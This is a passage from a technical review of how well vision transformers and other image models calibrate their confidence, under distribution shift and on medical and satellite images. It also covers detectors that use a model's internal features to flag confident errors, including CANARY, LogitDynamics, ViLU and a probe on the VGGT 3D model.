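Galil and colleagues also found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC, whereas Rabanser and Papernot saw almost no change in ranking. The models that benefited tended to need a temperature below 1, which makes predictions more confident. Lowering the temperature gives more weight to the runner-up class and less to the many classes with tiny probabilities. Those tiny probabilities can add up across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which may explain why scaling reordered more predictions there than on CIFAR-100.

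### Newer models start out underconfident

By 2025, several newer designs were more accurate than the original ViT. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three of them with three older models. The larger ImageNet collection in the table, called ImageNet-21k or ImageNet-22k, has about 14 million images.

| Model | Type | Training before the final stage on ImageNet |
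|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (older) | Convolutional | None |
| Swin-S3-B (older) | Transformer | None |
| ViT-B/16 (older) | Transformer | Larger ImageNet collection |
| BEiT-B/16 (newer) | Transformer | Larger collection, partly by predicting hidden parts of pictures |
| EVA-S/14 (newer) | Transformer | Larger collection, by predicting hidden parts of pictures |
| ConvNeXt-B (newer) | Convolutional | Larger ImageNet collection |

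The newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while ViT had 81.8% and 0.038. The newer models were underconfident, and the older ones were overconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%, nine points below its accuracy.

Temperature scaling easily corrected most of this miscalibration, though it barely helped Swin. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and ViT's to 0.021, which removed ViT's advantage. More flexible methods did even better on ordinary images. Hekler and colleagues interpret the higher errors before scaling as a departure from Minderer and colleagues' finding that accuracy and calibration improve together. But Minderer and colleagues had already found in 2021 that one accurate family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident, and had recommended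 comparing models after temperature scaling for this reason.

Hekler and colleagues did not establish why the newer models are underconfident. The best experimental evidence concerns label smoothing, a training technique that replaces a target of 1 for the true class with something lower. With smoothing strength λ and C classes, the target for the true class is

1 − λ + λ / C

and every other class gets λ / C. For λ = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target is about 0.90, so a network that reproduced its targets perfectly would report 0.90 and always be right. Minderer and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks with different amounts of smoothing and found that it lowered their confidence. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was also the only family in their study trained with it. Label smoothing is therefore a proven cause of underconfidence, though Hekler and colleagues list other candidates for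 their models, including heavy data augmentation and larger-scale pretraining.

### How shift can improve calibration

Hekler and colleagues then tested the six models on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Ninety-five came from ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and pixelation, at five levels of severity. The other two contain new photographs. ImageNet-V2 follows the original collection procedure, and ImageNet-A contains pictures selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

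As the corruptions became more severe, the older models' ECE rose while the newer models' fell, although all of them became less accurate. On ImageNet-V2, the newer models' ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on ordinary ImageNet, and the older models' was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. On ImageNet-A, the newer models' ECE stayed roughly stable while the older models' rose sharply. The ImageNet-A comparison is unfair to ResNet-50 because its errors determined which pictures went into the test.

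Confidence usually falls less than accuracy when pictures become harder, so an overconfident model becomes more overconfident, but an underconfident model first moves towards good calibration. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

| | Ordinary pictures | Moderate shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 70% | 45% |
| Average confidence as trained | 77% | 67% | 50% |
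| Difference | −9 | −3 | +5 |
| Average confidence after scaling | 86% | 78% | 63% |
| Difference | 0 | +8 | +18 |

The model is underconfident as trained, so its confidence appears to match its accuracy best under moderate distribution shift, where accuracy has fallen closer to its confidence. Temperature scaling on unshifted images removes the initial underconfidence, but the model is then overconfident under any shift.

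Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth, compared with no recalibration. The more complex methods also worsened its calibration at these levels. On ImageNet-V2, recalibration made EVA's calibration worse even though the shift was moderate. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration there but worsened it on ImageNet-A. Recalibration helped ResNet and ViT, which were not underconfident to begin with, on both sets, though less on ImageNet-A.

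Minderer and colleagues had described the same pattern in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent and warned against reading it as robustness. In their view, an underconfident model is best calibrated at a particular amount of shift and does worse when the shift is smaller or larger. After temperature scaling, every family in their study, including EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, became worse calibrated as corruption increased, and the networks trained without label smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity.

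Two of Hekler and colleagues' results suggest that the newer models' advantage is partly real. Shift changed the gap between confidence and accuracy less in the newer models than in the older ones, and the newer models still had lower ECE after recalibration under severe shift. The study did not measure how well confidence ranks correct predictions above errors, so it does not show that the newer models' errors are easier to find. A model can become better calibrated under shift just because it makes more mistakes at the same level of confidence.

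### A reversal on medical images

The same study fine-tuned two convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) and two transformers (ViT and BEiT) on four medical tasks, starting from their ImageNet weights. The tasks were to detect cancer in 780 breast ultrasound pictures, pneumonia in 5,586 chest X-rays of children, seven kinds of skin lesion in 10,015 photographs and four retinal conditions in 109,309 scans. On all four tasks, the two convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers.

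Temperature scaling worked about as well on the skin photographs as on ImageNet, but less well on the other three tasks. The more flexible methods, which had done best on ImageNet, were less reliable here than temperature scaling. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin photographs, ECE rose with the error rate in every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, so the improvement under shift seen on ImageNet had disappeared. They conclude that this improvement came from training on huge amounts of similar data, not from the architecture.

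They attribute the convolutional networks' advantage to their focus on local patterns at several scales, which suits standardised medical images. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. ResNet and ConvNeXt differ in age and training, so their shared advantage suggests that the architecture is responsible. However, four models is a small sample, and transformers may need a different fine-tuning procedure on small datasets.

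### Foundation models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts in the data, such as new hospitals, scanners, tissue stains and camera locations. They trained some models from scratch, using six architectures, and started others from DINOv2 and MAE, which learn from images without labels, or from CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with text.

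The fine-tuned models were better calibrated under shift, whichever recalibration method Roschewitz and colleagues used. Model size did not explain the difference. Among models trained from scratch, calibration tended to get worse as size increased, and a ViT-Base that started from DINOv2 was better calibrated than a ViT-Base without pretraining. Half of the tasks were medical, but the findings don't contradict Hekler and colleagues' medical results, because Hekler and colleagues compared architectures that were all pretrained, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch.

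The study also found a simple way to improve calibration under shift, which was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the pictures used for fitting the temperature. The textures made up about 10% of the set, and their target was an equal probability for every class. Because a single temperature applies to every picture, fitting it to these targets lowers confidence on all of them. This offsets overconfidence under shift but often worsens calibration on familiar pictures. Adding textures also tended to make results worse when several models were averaged in an ensemble. Ensembles of fine-tuned models, each calibrated separately before averaging, gave the best results overall.

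CLIP can also classify without fine-tuning, by comparing the picture with the name of each class and picking the best match. Minderer and colleagues found this version well calibrated for its accuracy, and Galil and colleagues found that their best calibrated CLIP model, which had an added classification layer, had a lower ECE than 96% of their models. But Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, found that their two CLIP models, a ViT and a ConvNeXt, were overconfident on ordinary ImageNet and on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Models trained on labels in the usual way had lower ECE on both, even though CLIP was more accurate on ImageNet-R.

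Vishniakov and colleagues think the difference arose because Minderer and colleagues used OpenAI's original models, while Vishniakov's team used OpenCLIP, a public reproduction trained on a different collection of pictures and captions. The results also vary with the task. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model of this kind without fine-tuning had an average ECE of 4.4% across ten datasets, ranging from 1.6% on everyday objects to 9.1% on satellite pictures. CLIP is therefore overconfident only in some versions and on some data.

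### Architecture, data, objective or regularisation

Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture was a major cause of good calibration, but they first ruled out model size and the amount of pretraining data. At a given accuracy, ViTs were better calibrated than BiT, a family of convolutional networks, and changing the size of a BiT model did not close the gap. More pretraining data did not close it either. When they pretrained the same BiT model on 1.3 million, about 13 million and 300 million images, its expected calibration error (ECE) after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185.

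With size and data ruled out, the rest of the training recipe remains a possible explanation. Later results make architecture a weak explanation for whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Kim and colleagues found ViT-B/16 underconfident, but Hekler and colleagues found a ViT-B/16 overconfident, like other older models they tested. Vishniakov and colleagues tested two more models with this architecture. The one trained on labels was slightly underconfident on renditions, and the CLIP version was overconfident. ConvNeXt, a convolutional model, was underconfident like the transformers BEiT and EVA.

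Architecture may still affect how much calibration error remains after recalibration, and how calibration develops on small specialised datasets. The medical results are the best evidence for this, although they favour convolutional networks over transformers.

Two studies suggest that some broad pretraining helps calibration under shift, but that adding more of the same data may not. Minderer and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining for BiT before a final stage on more than a million ImageNet pictures, and found that it made no difference. Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretraining with none, often on smaller and more specialised tasks where a model trained from scratch has less to learn from, and found a clear difference.

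The difference between CLIP and ordinary supervised models suggests that the training objective affects calibration. Vishniakov and colleagues could not separate this effect from that of the data, since their CLIP models learned from 400 million captioned pictures and the others from labelled ImageNet collections. Galil and colleagues provide stronger evidence from distillation, because they compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they were trained with it.

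Of the possible causes of over- or underconfidence, regularisation has the clearest support, because researchers have varied it while keeping the rest of the training fixed. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing with a penalty on overly certain predictions. Without recalibration, models trained this way had the lowest ECE under distribution shift on seven of the eight tasks. However, they were often worse calibrated on images similar to their training data. The combination mostly lowers confidence, which temperature scaling can do after training with less computation.

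### Measurements on current models

The newest image models are harder to assess because many come without a classifier. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, produces feature vectors, and users train their own final layer. *CanViT* (2026) notes that only the largest version, with 7 billion parameters, came with a final layer for ImageNet. The smaller versions have no single confidence to evaluate, because confidence depends on the layer the user adds.

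*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (Marković, Heins and colleagues, 2026) compares two final layers on a fixed DINOv3 model. One is an ordinary layer recalibrated by temperature scaling, and the other tracks uncertainty in its own weights. With the largest model, the layer that tracks uncertainty was more accurate and gave higher probability to the true classes on all five tasks. In a test of detecting unfamiliar pictures, the better of two alternatives raised 1.4 to 3.2 times as many false alarms as this layer did.

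*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) tested calibration under shift on satellite and aerial pictures by adding a simple classifier to each of 16 frozen models, including a transformer and a ConvNeXt version of DINOv3. On clean pictures, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.04 both for models pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures and for general-purpose models. With simulated cloud at the third of five severities, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and every model except Swin-Tiny was badly calibrated, with an ECE above 0.2. Motion blur of the same severity did much less damage, and 13 of the 16 models still had an ECE below 0.2.

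Good calibration on clean pictures barely predicted good calibration on cloudy ones. The rank correlation was 0.07, so only about 54% of pairs of models ranked in the same order on both. This contradicts Minderer and colleagues' hope that good calibration on familiar pictures would generally carry over to unexpected shifts. Their evidence came from models fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on variants of ImageNet, whereas Lehmann and colleagues tested fixed models on a different kind of picture.

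Models pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures became more overconfident than general-purpose models when the pictures deteriorated. Their features and confidence changed less, but the features lost just as much task-relevant information. Lehmann and colleagues counted the corrupted pictures whose features had changed a lot but which the model still misclassified with a confidence above 0.9. These made up about 14% of the total for the specialised models and 6% for the others. Lehmann and colleagues acknowledge that the link between stable features and overconfidence is a correlation.

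Temperature scaling and ensembles of final layers did not solve the problem. A classifier based on Gaussian processes, which represents its uncertainty explicitly, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures. *TrustMix* (2026), a recalibration method fitted only on ordinary pictures, is more promising. At the highest severity of corruption, it had the lowest ECE or tied for the lowest on all three datasets tested. Its ImageNet experiments used ResNet152 and the 2020 ViT-B/16, so they do not show whether it would help a current model that starts out underconfident.

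There appear to be no published calibration figures for SigLIP 2 on image classification, and no one seems to have repeated Hekler and colleagues' comparison on 97 shifts with SigLIP 2 or DINOv3. The closest evidence comes from the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, which includes the two models' predecessors.

Research on multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in words, mostly measures the confidence that a model states in its answer. In *VMMU* (2025), a benchmark in Vietnamese, GPT-4.1 stated an average confidence of 97% and had an ECE of 48%. The reasoning model o3 was the most accurate of those tested, but stated an average of only 57% and had an ECE of 18%. Both models are now old, but *VL-Calibration* (2026) also studies stated confidence in newer open models such as Qwen3-VL. These results cannot be transferred to a ViT classifier, because its confidence comes from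 a softmax over a fixed list of classes and not from generated text.

### What a confidence of 90% means

On familiar pictures, a ViT's 90% confidence is usually a reasonable estimate of its accuracy if the model has been recalibrated on labelled pictures from the same source. An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02 suggests that about 88 to 92 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence are right, but ECE is an average over all confidence levels, and the error at 90% may be larger. An engineer can check that level directly by measuring accuracy on labelled predictions with confidence near 90%. The standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 predictions and 1 point with 900.

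Without recalibration, the architecture alone doesn't show whether a vision transformer is overconfident or underconfident. The user also needs to know how it was trained. At 90% confidence, a recent model trained with strong regularisation may be right more than 90% of the time, while a CLIP model may be right less than 90% of the time. Calibration results on ImageNet are a poor guide to how well a medical classifier is calibrated.

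When a model is 90% confident, its true accuracy is probably lower on shifted pictures than on familiar ones, but the size of the drop can't be read from the confidence score. A mild shift may lower accuracy by a few points, or may even bring an underconfident model's confidence closer to its accuracy. Under severe cloud in the satellite study, the models had an average accuracy of 15% and an ECE between 0.32 and 0.82. Recalibration on familiar pictures does not prevent this, and with a model like EVA it can increase the calibration error.

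Abstaining on a fixed share of pictures does not help much in such a case either. At 15% accuracy, a system that withholds its least confident 10% of answers can be right on at most 17% of the rest, even if every withheld answer is wrong. A fixed confidence threshold would withhold more answers if confidence fell with accuracy, but in these experiments confidence fell too little.

Even when 90% is exactly right, ten of every 100 such answers are wrong, and recalibration cannot single them out.

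## Finding confident errors from a vision transformer's internal signals

When a right answer and a wrong one have the same confidence, a detector needs more evidence about each picture to tell them apart. A vision transformer produces a lot of potential evidence while computing its answer, and researchers have looked for signs of error in its patches, feature vector and earlier layers.

### What the final probability leaves out

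Maximum softmax probability (MSP) loses information by reducing ViT-B/16's 1,000 logits to a single number, so two pictures with very different logits can both have an MSP of 0.90. The head that produces the logits need not lose any information, because, as Shin and Kim point out, 1,000 logits can preserve everything in a vector of 768 features.

The head doesn't receive the patch vectors. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested whether these vectors contain evidence for the correct class that the model's answer doesn't reflect. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, pasted them onto other backgrounds and ran ViT-B/16 on 75,000 of the resulting images. They then applied the head to each patch vector to see which class scored highest.

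In some errors, called "found-but-lost", many patches favoured the right class but the class token did not. Until the second-to-last layer, the patches and the class token moved towards the object's class. In the last layer, the patches moved closer still, while the class token moved away. In 98.7% of these errors, the right class was still among the class token's top five, typically in second place.

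Bersch and colleagues wrote a rule that switches to the runner-up class when three conditions hold: its logit is close behind, the patches that support it are more tightly clustered, and the two classes are not too similar. For every 1,000 composite pictures, the rule corrected 57 found-but-lost errors and made 6 right answers wrong. They present it as a diagnostic, not a method for deployment, because they chose its thresholds on the same labelled pictures they used to measure its success. As the backgrounds became less related to the objects, most of the additional errors had few patches favouring the right class, so there was little for the rule to recover.

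In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in models that combine video with other inputs. A model's confidence from all inputs combined was lower than its confidence from a single input more often when its answer was wrong than when it was right.

### Why a simple distance often fails

One idea is to compare an image's feature vector with those of images the model classified correctly. If the model labels an image "fox" but its features differ from those of correctly classified foxes, the label may be wrong.

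*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested a simple version on a small convolutional network with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test pictures. The distance from a picture to the average correctly classified example of its predicted class had an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.923 for MSP. The paper then used logistic regression to combine the distance with MSP and entropy (how widely the probabilities are spread over the classes). The combination reached only 0.881, so adding the distance made the ranking worse.

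Gogulapati also set thresholds to keep the error rate among answered pictures below 5%. Out of 1,000 pictures, the network got about 71 wrong. Entropy alone and entropy combined with distance each withheld about 53 of these errors and let about 18 through, but entropy alone withheld 98 right answers, while the combination withheld 141. These results come from one network, one dataset and one training run.

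Shin and Kim explain that such distances add little because training concentrates the features that separate classes in the directions the head uses. A distance over the full vector therefore mostly repeats what MSP already measures. In their experiments on ViT-B/16, comparing a picture with its predicted class instead of with all training pictures raised a distance score's AUROC by 5.6 points when the score was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with MSP.

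Redundancy does not explain why the distance made the results worse in Gogulapati's experiment. Gogulapati suggests that the fitting method may matter, because logistic regression estimates the probability of an error and does not directly optimise the ranking.

Under distribution shift, some distances do no better than guessing. Across 77 shifted versions of ImageNet, a nearest-neighbour distance over ViT-B/16's full feature vector had a mean AUROC of 0.49. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features, averaged 0.42 on ViT-B/16 but 0.81 on ConvNeXt-B. A distance that works on one model may therefore fail on another.

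### CANARY step by step

Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, keeps MSP as its main evidence and adds a more carefully chosen distance. It does not change the classifier. The numbers below are for ViT-B/16.

The engineer starts with the feature vectors of all training pictures that the model classified correctly. Principal component analysis finds the 512 directions in which these vectors vary most. If V is the matrix with these directions as columns, μ is the average vector and φ(x) is the feature vector of picture x, the residual is

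r(x) = (I − V Vᵀ)(φ(x) − μ)

This removes the 512 main directions and leaves 256 dimensions of less prominent variation.

CANARY stores the residuals of the correctly classified training pictures, sorted by class. When the classifier labels a new picture "fox", CANARY measures the distance from that picture's residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among the stored fox residuals. A large distance means the picture is unusual for a fox.

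This distance and MSP are on different scales, so CANARY converts both to percentiles, using validation pictures that the model classified correctly. The residual score s_r(x) is the share of these pictures with a larger distance than the new one. The confidence score s_m(x) is the share with an MSP no higher than the new one's. Both scores are low for suspicious answers. CANARY then combines them:

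S(x) = w · ln s_m(x) + (1 − w) · ln s_r(x)

The engineer chooses the weight w that gives the best AUROC on unshifted, labelled validation images. The chosen w is 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network.

The weight strongly affects how much an unusual residual lowers the score. Suppose two pictures both get the answer "fox" with the same MSP, giving s_m = 0.60, but one has an ordinary residual (s_r = 0.70) and the other an unusual one (s_r = 0.02). At a weight of 0.95, the unusual residual lowers the score as much as a drop in s_m from 0.60 to 0.50 would. At a weight of 0.70, it lowers the score as much as a drop in s_m from 0.60 to 0.13. On ViT-B/16, the residual therefore mostly reorders answers that already have similar confidence.

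### How much CANARY improves on MSP

Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five models, each under 77 conditions: 15 kinds of corruption at five severities, plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Of the 385 combinations, CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 by e-AURC and in 379 by AUROC. Its largest loss in AUROC was 0.0002. It was the best of 20 detectors in 308 combinations by e-AURC.

The improvements were small where MSP was already good, as the averages over the 77 conditions show.

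| Model | Weight on MSP | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 |

Out of 10,000 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, CANARY orders about 8 more correctly than MSP on ViT-B/16, and about 88 more on EfficientNet-B4. Shin and Kim evaluated the ranking without setting a threshold, so their results can't be converted into errors caught per 1,000 pictures.

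The count of 382 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it includes tiny improvements and many of the conditions are different severities of the same corruption. Only ten of the 385 conditions use separately collected pictures instead of artificial corruptions. The design also makes large losses unlikely, because a weight close to 1 gives nearly the same ranking as MSP.

Shin and Kim found that CANARY helps more when MSP performs less well on a model's unshifted validation images. They compared two ViT-B/16 models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning. On one, MSP had a validation AUROC of 0.878 and CANARY's average gain under shift was 0.0008. On the other, the AUROC was 0.865 and the gain was 0.0042. They conclude that the gain depends on how well MSP performs, although the fine-tuning could also have changed how informative the residual is. Either way, an engineer can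 use a labelled validation set to estimate before deployment whether CANARY is worth adding.

Another detector, fDBD, uses the distance to the boundaries between classes. With ViT-B/16, it did better than CANARY on the separately collected pictures, with an AUROC of 0.699 versus 0.687 on ImageNet-A and 0.856 versus 0.829 on ImageNet-R. But over all 77 conditions fDBD averaged only 0.815, well below MSP. An operator who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect would have trouble choosing between the detectors.

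Removing the main directions mattered less than the theory suggests. Shin and Kim varied the share of directions removed from 0 to 90%, and the combined AUROC changed by at most 0.0021 on any of the five main models. On Swin-B, a transformer on which CANARY gained 0.019 on ImageNet-R, it changed by less than 0.001 when they removed anywhere from 0 to 512 directions. They argue that the combination with MSP makes the redundant directions harmless. If so, most of the improvement comes from comparing an image with its nearest neighbours in the predicted class and from tuning the weight. Removing directions still reduces the data to store.

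Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY's distance cannot reveal an error when a picture looks typical of the wrong class in both its residual and its main features. They believe that such errors are only a subset of the hard cases, because CANARY still improved on MSP on ImageNet-A. On ViT-B/16, however, that improvement was from 0.684 to 0.687, so the detector still ranked many of these errors above right answers.

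### Tracking the leading class through the layers

A model's earlier layers may also show whether an answer was uncertain. *LogitDynamics* (Beigelman and Freiman, 2026) adapts this idea from research that uses language models' internal activations to detect false statements. Its detector, also called LogitDynamics, tracks how the evidence for each class changes from layer to layer in a ViT-Large.

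The method attaches a small linear head to the class token in each of the last L layers and trains these heads to predict the true class, without changing the ViT. At each of these layers and at the model's final output, the detector records the logit of the class the full model chose and the K highest logits among the other classes. This gives (L + 1)(K + 1) numbers, or 36 if L and K are both 5.

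Seven further features describe how stable the leading classes are. One is the switch rate, the share of steps at which the leading class changes:

SR = (1/L) Σ_ℓ [c_ℓ ≠ c_(ℓ+1)]

Here c_ℓ is the leading class at position ℓ, and the bracket is 1 if the two classes differ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the leading classes in the last five layers and the final output are dog, dog, fox, dog, fox, fox. The leader changes at three of the five steps, so the switch rate is 0.6. Another feature, commitment depth, measures how late the final class takes the lead for good. It is 0.8 in this example and would be 0 if fox had led throughout. The remaining features include how many classes ever lead and how much the top K classes overlap between neighbouring layers.

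Finally, a linear classifier turns these numbers into an error score. Beigelman and Freiman trained it on the model's right and wrong answers on labelled pictures. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for the main comparisons. Places365 contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the ViT | 20.34% | 6.91% | 44.5% |
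| Entropy | 0.5766 | 0.3967 | 0.7038 |
| Margin between the top two logits | 0.5471 | 0.4197 | 0.6728 |
| Linear classifier on the final top-K logits | 0.6098 | 0.4164 | 0.7283 |
| Linear classifier on internal activations | 0.5420 | 0.3050 | 0.5736 |
| LogitDynamics | 0.6458 | 0.4430 | 0.7232 |

Random flagging would score about 0.20 on ImageNet, so all the detectors there found a useful signal. The baselines don't include MSP, but entropy is a reasonable substitute because the two had almost identical AUROCs in Gogulapati's experiment.

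LogitDynamics beat entropy on ImageNet by 0.069, and a linear classifier that used only the final logits beat entropy by 0.033. Almost half of LogitDynamics' advantage therefore came from learning on labelled errors, without the earlier layers. The rest may come from the earlier layers, but it may also come from the roughly 34,000 labelled pictures that Beigelman and Freiman used to train the extra heads, and their comparison does not separate the two.

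The other datasets give weaker support. On Places365, LogitDynamics scored slightly below the classifier on final logits. On CIFAR-100, it scored 0.023 higher than the margin, the next-best method, but the test set had only 1,500 pictures and about 104 errors.

The stability features do not explain the lead on ImageNet. Adding them lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.011 on average when Beigelman and Freiman trained and tested on the same dataset, but raised it by 0.016 when they tested on a different one. This suggests that stability is a more general sign of error than the logits.

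LogitDynamics also kept more of its performance on a new dataset than the other detectors did, and the classifier on internal activations lost much more. But Beigelman and Freiman retrained the layer heads with labels from the new dataset and rescaled the features to fit it, so this was not a transfer to unlabelled data. Only the rule that turns features into an error score carried over unchanged. They set no threshold, so the results don't show how many errors LogitDynamics would catch per 1,000 pictures.

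### Vision-language models

When CLIP and similar models classify a picture without fine-tuning, their usual confidence score is the probability of the best-matching class name, which corresponds to MSP. Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network, ViLU, to estimate the probability that CLIP's answer is wrong. ViLU receives the vector for the picture, the vector for the class name that CLIP chose and a weighted mixture of the vectors for all candidate names.

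ViLU beat CLIP's own confidence on all 13 classification datasets. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.895, compared with 0.808 for CLIP's confidence. Most of the improvement depended on using CLIP's predicted class. A version that used only the picture reached 0.787, below CLIP's confidence. Adding the name of the predicted class raised this to 0.888, and adding the mixture of all class names raised it to 0.895. CANARY also uses the predicted class, since it compares each picture with examples of that class. ViLU's mixture mattered more for matching pictures with captions, where the candidates change from batch to batch. On CC12M, a large collection of captioned web pictures, it raised AUROC from 0.889 to 0.952.

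These results depend on labelled examples of CLIP's right and wrong answers. ViLU needed about 2.5% of the ImageNet data, or roughly 32,000 pictures, to beat CLIP's confidence. Lafon and colleagues also trained a version on CC12M and tested it on 12 other datasets without further training. They describe this version as consistently better than CLIP's confidence, but its false-positive rate was lower on only eight of the 12. The average rate was 68.6%, against 70.5% for CLIP's confidence.

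Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on ImageNet and tested it on sketches of the same classes. Its false-positive rate was 73.1%, slightly worse than the 70.9% for CLIP's own confidence. Five labelled sketches per class, 5,000 in total, lowered ViLU's rate to 54.4%. On ImageNet-V2, which is much closer to ImageNet's pictures, ViLU needed no new labels to do clearly better than CLIP's confidence.

In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) tried to make such a detector easier to interpret by using a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The features often correspond to concepts a person can recognise. The detector takes the 300 strongest of 49,152 features from CLIP's second-to-last layer and predicts whether CLIP's answer is right. It also predicts whether an error is ordinary, caused by a corrupted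 picture, or caused by a deliberate attack.

FailSAE had an AUROC of 0.939 on CIFAR-10, 0.856 on CIFAR-100 and 0.814 on ImageNet. These figures can't be compared with ViLU's because the test sets included corrupted and attacked images. A version that used the raw activations did worse on all three datasets. Ma and colleagues found that features for specific classes were weaker when CLIP was wrong, while ambiguous or style-related features were stronger. This could help people reviewing flagged answers see what went wrong.

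### A 3D model with unreliable confidence

Strong evidence that internal features can reveal confident errors comes from VGGT, a 3D reconstruction model rather than a classifier. From images of a scene, it predicts the scene's three-dimensional structure and the position and orientation of each camera. It gives a confidence for each point in the scene but none for the cameras. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (Srinivasan and Nordström, 2026) investigates whether the model's internal features show when its camera predictions are wrong.

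Srinivasan and Nordström used 903 difficult image pairs on which people had marked matching points. If VGGT has placed the cameras correctly, the match for each point in one image should lie on a particular line in the other. They counted a failure when the median distance from these lines was more than 50 pixels, and 34.9% of the pairs failed. They then trained a probe, a logistic regression on VGGT's features, to predict the failures, and always tested it on categories of pairs that were not in its training data.

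The probe had an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.797 for VGGT's own confidence. A classifier trained on everything VGGT outputs reached only 0.777, so the probe used evidence that was hard to find in the outputs. At the thresholds given in the study, both methods flag about 390 of every 1,000 pairs.

| Per 1,000 image pairs | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on internal features | 306 | 43 | 82 |
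| VGGT's confidence | 238 | 111 | 150 |

Srinivasan and Nordström also divided the pairs into four equal groups by VGGT's confidence. From the least to the most confident group, confidence had AUROCs of 0.47, 0.61, 0.64 and 0.57, while the probe had 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.82. This comparison favours the probe because pairs in the same group have similar confidence, which makes them hard to distinguish by confidence alone. A fairer test uses the more confident half of all pairs, of which 12.2% failed. On this half, the probe had an AUROC of 0.900 and confidence had 0.699, so the probe found many errors that VGGT's confidence did not reveal.

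An ordinary image classifier probably would not benefit as much, because the signal apparently came from comparing two views of the same scene, and a classifier receives only one. VGGT first processes each image separately with a vision transformer, and probes on that part never exceeded an AUROC of 0.652. In the layers that then combine the two images, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.93 within four middle blocks.

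### How far this is self-detection

All these detectors can judge a new answer without its label, but each of them relied on labelled data beforehand.

| Detector | Labelled data used to build it |
|---|---|
| CANARY | The classifier's training pictures and a validation set from the same source |
| LogitDynamics | Pictures for training the layer heads, and labelled right and wrong answers |
| ViLU | Labelled right and wrong answers |
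| FailSAE | Labelled right and wrong answers, including some on corrupted and attacked pictures |
| VGGT probe | Image pairs with matching points marked by people |

CANARY comes closest to using only what a developer already has. It learns what correct answers look like and needs labelled errors only to choose one weight. The other detectors learn directly from errors, which allows larger improvements but makes them depend on the kinds of error in their training data.

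The VGGT probe gave mixed results when Srinivasan and Nordström applied it without retraining to ScanNet, a set of indoor scenes. It was better than VGGT's confidence at detecting wrong camera rotations, with an AUROC of 0.795 against 0.587, though there were only 32 such failures. However, most of the large errors on ScanNet were in the direction of movement between two cameras that were close together. On the 115 largest errors, the probe's AUROC was 0.442, which is worse than guessing, while confidence reached 0.636. A new probe trained on labelled ScanNet failures reached 0.910, so VGGT's features did contain evidence of the errors that the original probe had not learned to use.

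Choosing a threshold also requires labelled pictures. Gogulapati wanted 95% confidence that the model would be wrong on no more than 5% of the pictures it answered. With 250 labelled pictures, neither the distance score nor its combination with MSP and entropy met that requirement at any threshold. The combination did meet it with 1,000 labelled pictures, but the guarantee still assumed that future pictures would come from the same source as the labelled ones.

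Srinivasan and Nordström did find one signal that requires no training on failures. They measured how similar VGGT's internal features were for the two images of a pair, and low similarity suggested an error. Similarity in the last block detected errors with an AUROC of 0.837, better than VGGT's confidence. In a second 3D model, π³, the AUROC never exceeded 0.69. In VGGT, it was also no higher than that until the last third of the layers that combine the images. The researchers needed labelled failures to find where the signal worked.

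## From detecting an error to correcting it

The second premise of autonomous correction is that a system can replace a detected error with something better. Good detection does not guarantee this. Even if a detector finds most of a classifier's errors, replacing every flagged answer with another can make the results worse.

### When replacement helps

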